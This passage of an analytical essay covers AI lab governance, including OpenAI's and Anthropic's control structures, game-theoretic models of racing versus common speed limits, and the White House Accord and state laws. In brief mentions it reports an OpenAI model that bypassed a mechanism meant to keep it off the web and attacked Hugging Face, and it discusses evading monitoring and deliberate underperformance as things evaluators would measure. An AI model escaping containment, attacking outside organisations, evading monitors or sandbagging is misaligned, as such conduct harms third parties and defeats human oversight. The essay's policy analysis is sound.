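Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and afterwards Altman was still in charge while prominent safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, but such directors would also have been less willing to put safety ahead of returns, which was what the guardians were there to do.

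*Amoral Drift* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the board had too little power over staff and suppliers. The two accounts are more compatible than they appear. The board had the formal power to start a crisis but too little practical power to resist employees and Microsoft, who forced it to retreat. The mission suffered only because of that retreat, so Fried and Reiter's "double trouble" depends on the pressure that *Amoral Drift* describes. Their claim about investors is weaker, since the dismissal put OpenAI's investors at risk but did them little lasting harm, judging by the $80 billion valuation three months later.

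It is also unclear how far the board acted out of concern for safety. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. If distrust was the main cause, the crisis is weaker evidence about what happens when a board chooses safety over profit, but it is still good evidence of who could overrule the board.

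### Companies that foundations control

Foundations and trusts control several successful companies that have had no such crisis. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the drug company's directors and funds medical research. Fried and Reiter argue that these cases should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because both foundations need their companies to make money to fund their charitable work. OpenAI's guardians, by contrast, might help humanity by releasing fewer models.

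Bosch and Patagonia do not depend on outside investors for capital. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch's equity, and a separate trust has 93% of the votes. At Patagonia, a trust holds all the voting shares and a non-profit owns the rest. The people who control these companies can sacrifice profit without worrying about the next sale of shares, but a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts can hardly operate without outside capital.

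Novo Nordisk's example supports one part of the labs' design, foundation control of the board. At Novo Nordisk, this control deters takeover bids and makes hedge fund campaigns almost impossible, so a foundation can block the route to amoral drift that Hart and Zingales modelled. Foundation control does not protect against pressure from suppliers or staff.

### What protects the missions now

OpenAI originally planned to reduce its non-profit to a large shareholder without control of the company. It abandoned that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve the change. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control largely because of these officials.

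| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven |
| Guardians' financial stake | 26% of the company, with a right to more if its value rises enough | None |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, stockholders' finances and others' interests |
| Outside enforcement | State attorneys general | The company and some large, long-term stockholders |

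The Foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year, but the Foundation can immediately fill the vacancies. Still, Fried and Reiter doubt that the Foundation's current directors will use their powers against investors. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, and higher profits give the Foundation more money for causes they favour. If they do too little, the attorneys general may lack the will or the resources to intervene.

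Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because public benefit status does not make directors accountable to the public. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. However, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's legal advisers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The advisers called this power a "failsafe". Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and argue that it makes guardians less likely to do too much and more likely to do too little.

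loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter in October 2026 and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. It is therefore unclear whether stockholders kept the power after the share offering. Even if they did, they may find it hard to use. The offering gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, so if the supermajority rule counts that share, the founders can block any attempt to remove the trust.

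The founders' share also elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a condition on one of the trust's four seats. If the trust picks a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let employees decide by vote. A director seated by that vote could join the founders' three directors and outvote the trust's other three. Mowshowitz probably means this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

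Public investors have little formal power over Anthropic, and its major suppliers have even less. Market pressure can still affect the company through its compute bills and through employees whose wealth depends on the share price. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth weakens their personal interest in profit, but the causes they support will still gain if the share price rises.

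OpenAI has delayed its share offering, reportedly for reasons of both safety and valuation. The two are hard to separate, because investors would probably pay less for a company whose models had recently attacked outside organisations. Waiting for a better price would be ordinary self-interest, so the delay is a sacrifice only if OpenAI could have sold shares on good terms and chose to fix its safety problems first. OpenAI's charter allows its directors to make that choice, but a long delay would leave employees with much of their wealth in shares that are hard to sell, unless OpenAI arranges private sales as it has before.

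## Commitments that bind every lab

A common rule, meaning a limit or duty that applies to every competing lab, puts a cautious lab at less of a disadvantage because its competitors slow down too. Such a rule also fits Friedman's doctrine, which left the rules of the game to government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

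### What a common rule could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the difference a common rule might make. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. In the model, more capable AI systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later system safer.

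The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if it had no lead. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

Now consider a lab that could delay by one month. Waiting costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because later profits are worth less, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. In return, it reduces only the danger from its own models, which is a third of the total. Let V be the reduction in total hazard (the monthly risks added up) if all three labs waited a month. The lab will wait on its own only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, so

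V ≥ 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

Under a common rule, no lab loses ground to the others and the whole hazard falls, so waiting is worthwhile for the labs whenever V ≥ 0.25%. A month's delay must therefore improve safety 33 times as much to be worthwhile for a racing lab as it must for the three labs acting together. In general, with N labs, a discount rate r, a prize worth a share π of the industry's value, and a sensitivity κ to arriving early, waiting is worthwhile for a racing lab when V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, and under the common rule when V ≥ r.

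| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 69 months (rivals about 20) | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a ban. Capabilities still advance only because compute in the model doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Few governments would impose a rule this strict, so the one with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what might be feasible.

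One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. That is a large reduction for a single company, but it depends partly on the other labs slowing down in response. In the NBER model, a firm's credible commitment also slows its rivals. Gan finds that rivals may instead speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

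These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model is therefore not evidence that labs are racing or that catastrophe is likely. If the risk under racing is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would push labs to spend more than half their compute on research. The length of the takeoff matters less, since a common rule still reduces the risk from 75% to 4% when the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18.

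The result depends most on the assumption that AI becomes safer over time. If safety knowledge did not build up, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are. If researchers learn mainly by studying the most advanced models, an early delay would achieve less.

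A common rule should also weaken the pressure from staff and investors. An engineer who resents a limit cannot escape it by joining a rival under the same limit, so the threat to leave, which defeated OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023, would be much weaker. The labs would still have to pay for the compute they have ordered. Gan points out that a limit on research frees compute for customers, so a lab could sell more use of its existing models while it waited. It is uncertain whether those sales would cover bills that labs took on expecting much better models.

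### Restraint without enforcement

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and never change it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks a pact, and a voluntary limit on speed collapses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that care only about profit can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily in the background, and whenever the more capable firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, and the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other.

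The threat of renewed racing can help keep labs restrained if they notice cheating quickly enough. Suppose each lab earns 10 a month while both hold back and 6 once both race, and a lab that secretly speeds up earns 14 a month until its rival notices and responds. If the rival notices after one month, the lab that cheated gains 4 and then loses 44 over the rest of the year. If the rival takes eight months to notice, it gains 32 and loses only 16.

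Labs develop and test models privately before releasing them, so rivals may well take months to notice a new capability. Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer gap between developing a capability and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a lab that cheats can build a bigger lead in secret. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model seems to support the opposite conclusion, since hostile teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities. But those teams made a single choice and could not retaliate, and openness is more useful when labs can respond to what they learn.

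### Existing laws and current proposals

| | Applies to | Main duties | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Four layers of safety controls and audits | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | None specified |
| OpenAI's proposal | Labs that agree to it | Stay below shared capability limits until safeguards are adequate | Not specified | Not specified |
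| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| Bills before Congress | Frontier developers | Undergo evaluations and, in one bill, obtain approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government could block a dangerous model |

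Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team test these controls. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Companies need not publish the audit results, so the public might never learn of a breach. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

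The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves each lab's reward for racing unchanged. If audits persuaded every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the labs would put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, it would fall to 4%. The 54% figure rests on too pessimistic an assumption about the labs' behaviour, because the model leaves out the fact that a lab with no compute left for customers would have no revenue. The comparison still illustrates how a lab can comply with a safety requirement and go faster.

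The record of voluntary commitments is mixed. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices. That part of their promise therefore required no change. Such practices also do not always work. The OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

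Labs have since gone further on outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors, though OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. The labs might have done this without the accord. Still, these arrangements contrast with Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause, and suggest that labs find it easier to accept outside scrutiny than to commit to pausing.

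OpenAI's own proposal does address capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or the consequences of a breach. OpenAI argues that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules, and says its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost".

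The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word or word fragment is, on average, as uncertain as picking from ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a few days earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Publishing them is a small sacrifice, and it provides the kind of information that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to trust each other.

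Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected to basing a limit on pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.

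Kaplan also argues that a lab could avoid the limit by altering its training to worsen its loss without weakening the model. The limit would also give labs a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan suggests measuring a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but labs would have to agree on how to weigh them. Outside evaluators with good access could look for deliberate underperformance.

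### Duties with legal force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law will apply from January 2027 to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and will give them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

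These laws stop a lab from gaining an advantage by keeping its safety plans secret, but they do not limit its speed. The fines are also small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. Bad publicity and lost customers would probably hurt a violator more than the fine. The penalty is more serious under the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). For a company with Anthropic's revenue, that would be about $2 billion.

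*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a lab to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, which would remove some of the reward for rushing but leave the lab free to keep developing models internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it comes closest to the rule in Gan's model. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and the takeoff in Gan's baseline is over by then.

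Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. They include evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

### Objections to common rules

An agreement between labs to do less research could break competition law, since it would deprive customers of better products. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. However, US authorities assess qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared safety test would be easier to defend than a shared limit on research, and an agreement on prices would be much harder to defend. Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because each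 lab would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so a rule that delayed American labs by a year could use up their lead, and Gan's 69-month takeoff certainly would. Supporters of a rule can answer that the government can protect the lead by restricting access to chips. In November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, twice as long as now, if it loses that access entirely. This would protect the American lead during a moderate delay but not during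 one of several years. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but each country would have to see what the other was developing.

Developers also cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yet in Gan's model, complete openness has the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Actual releases come late and leave out much of the research, so labs can still gain from racing. Full publication would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model does not include.

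Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs have already complained about a private, voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which followed a White House meeting with the largest companies. New York's revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it could also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53% when two labs race instead of three, so keeping competitors out could make both AI safer and the remaining labs richer.

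This is why labs' calls for regulation arouse suspicion, as similar calls from other businesses did in Friedman. In Gan's model, a common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff. But players in any prisoner's dilemma gain from a rule that binds them all, and the public may gain too if the danger is real. Self-interest is therefore weak evidence against a proposal. A more useful test is whether a lab supports terms that could make it lose its position. OpenAI's proposal does not yet pass, because it contains no limit that would stop any of OpenAI's models. Amodei's speed limit could pass if Anthropic backed a specific figure and accepted outside enforcement while it was in the lead.
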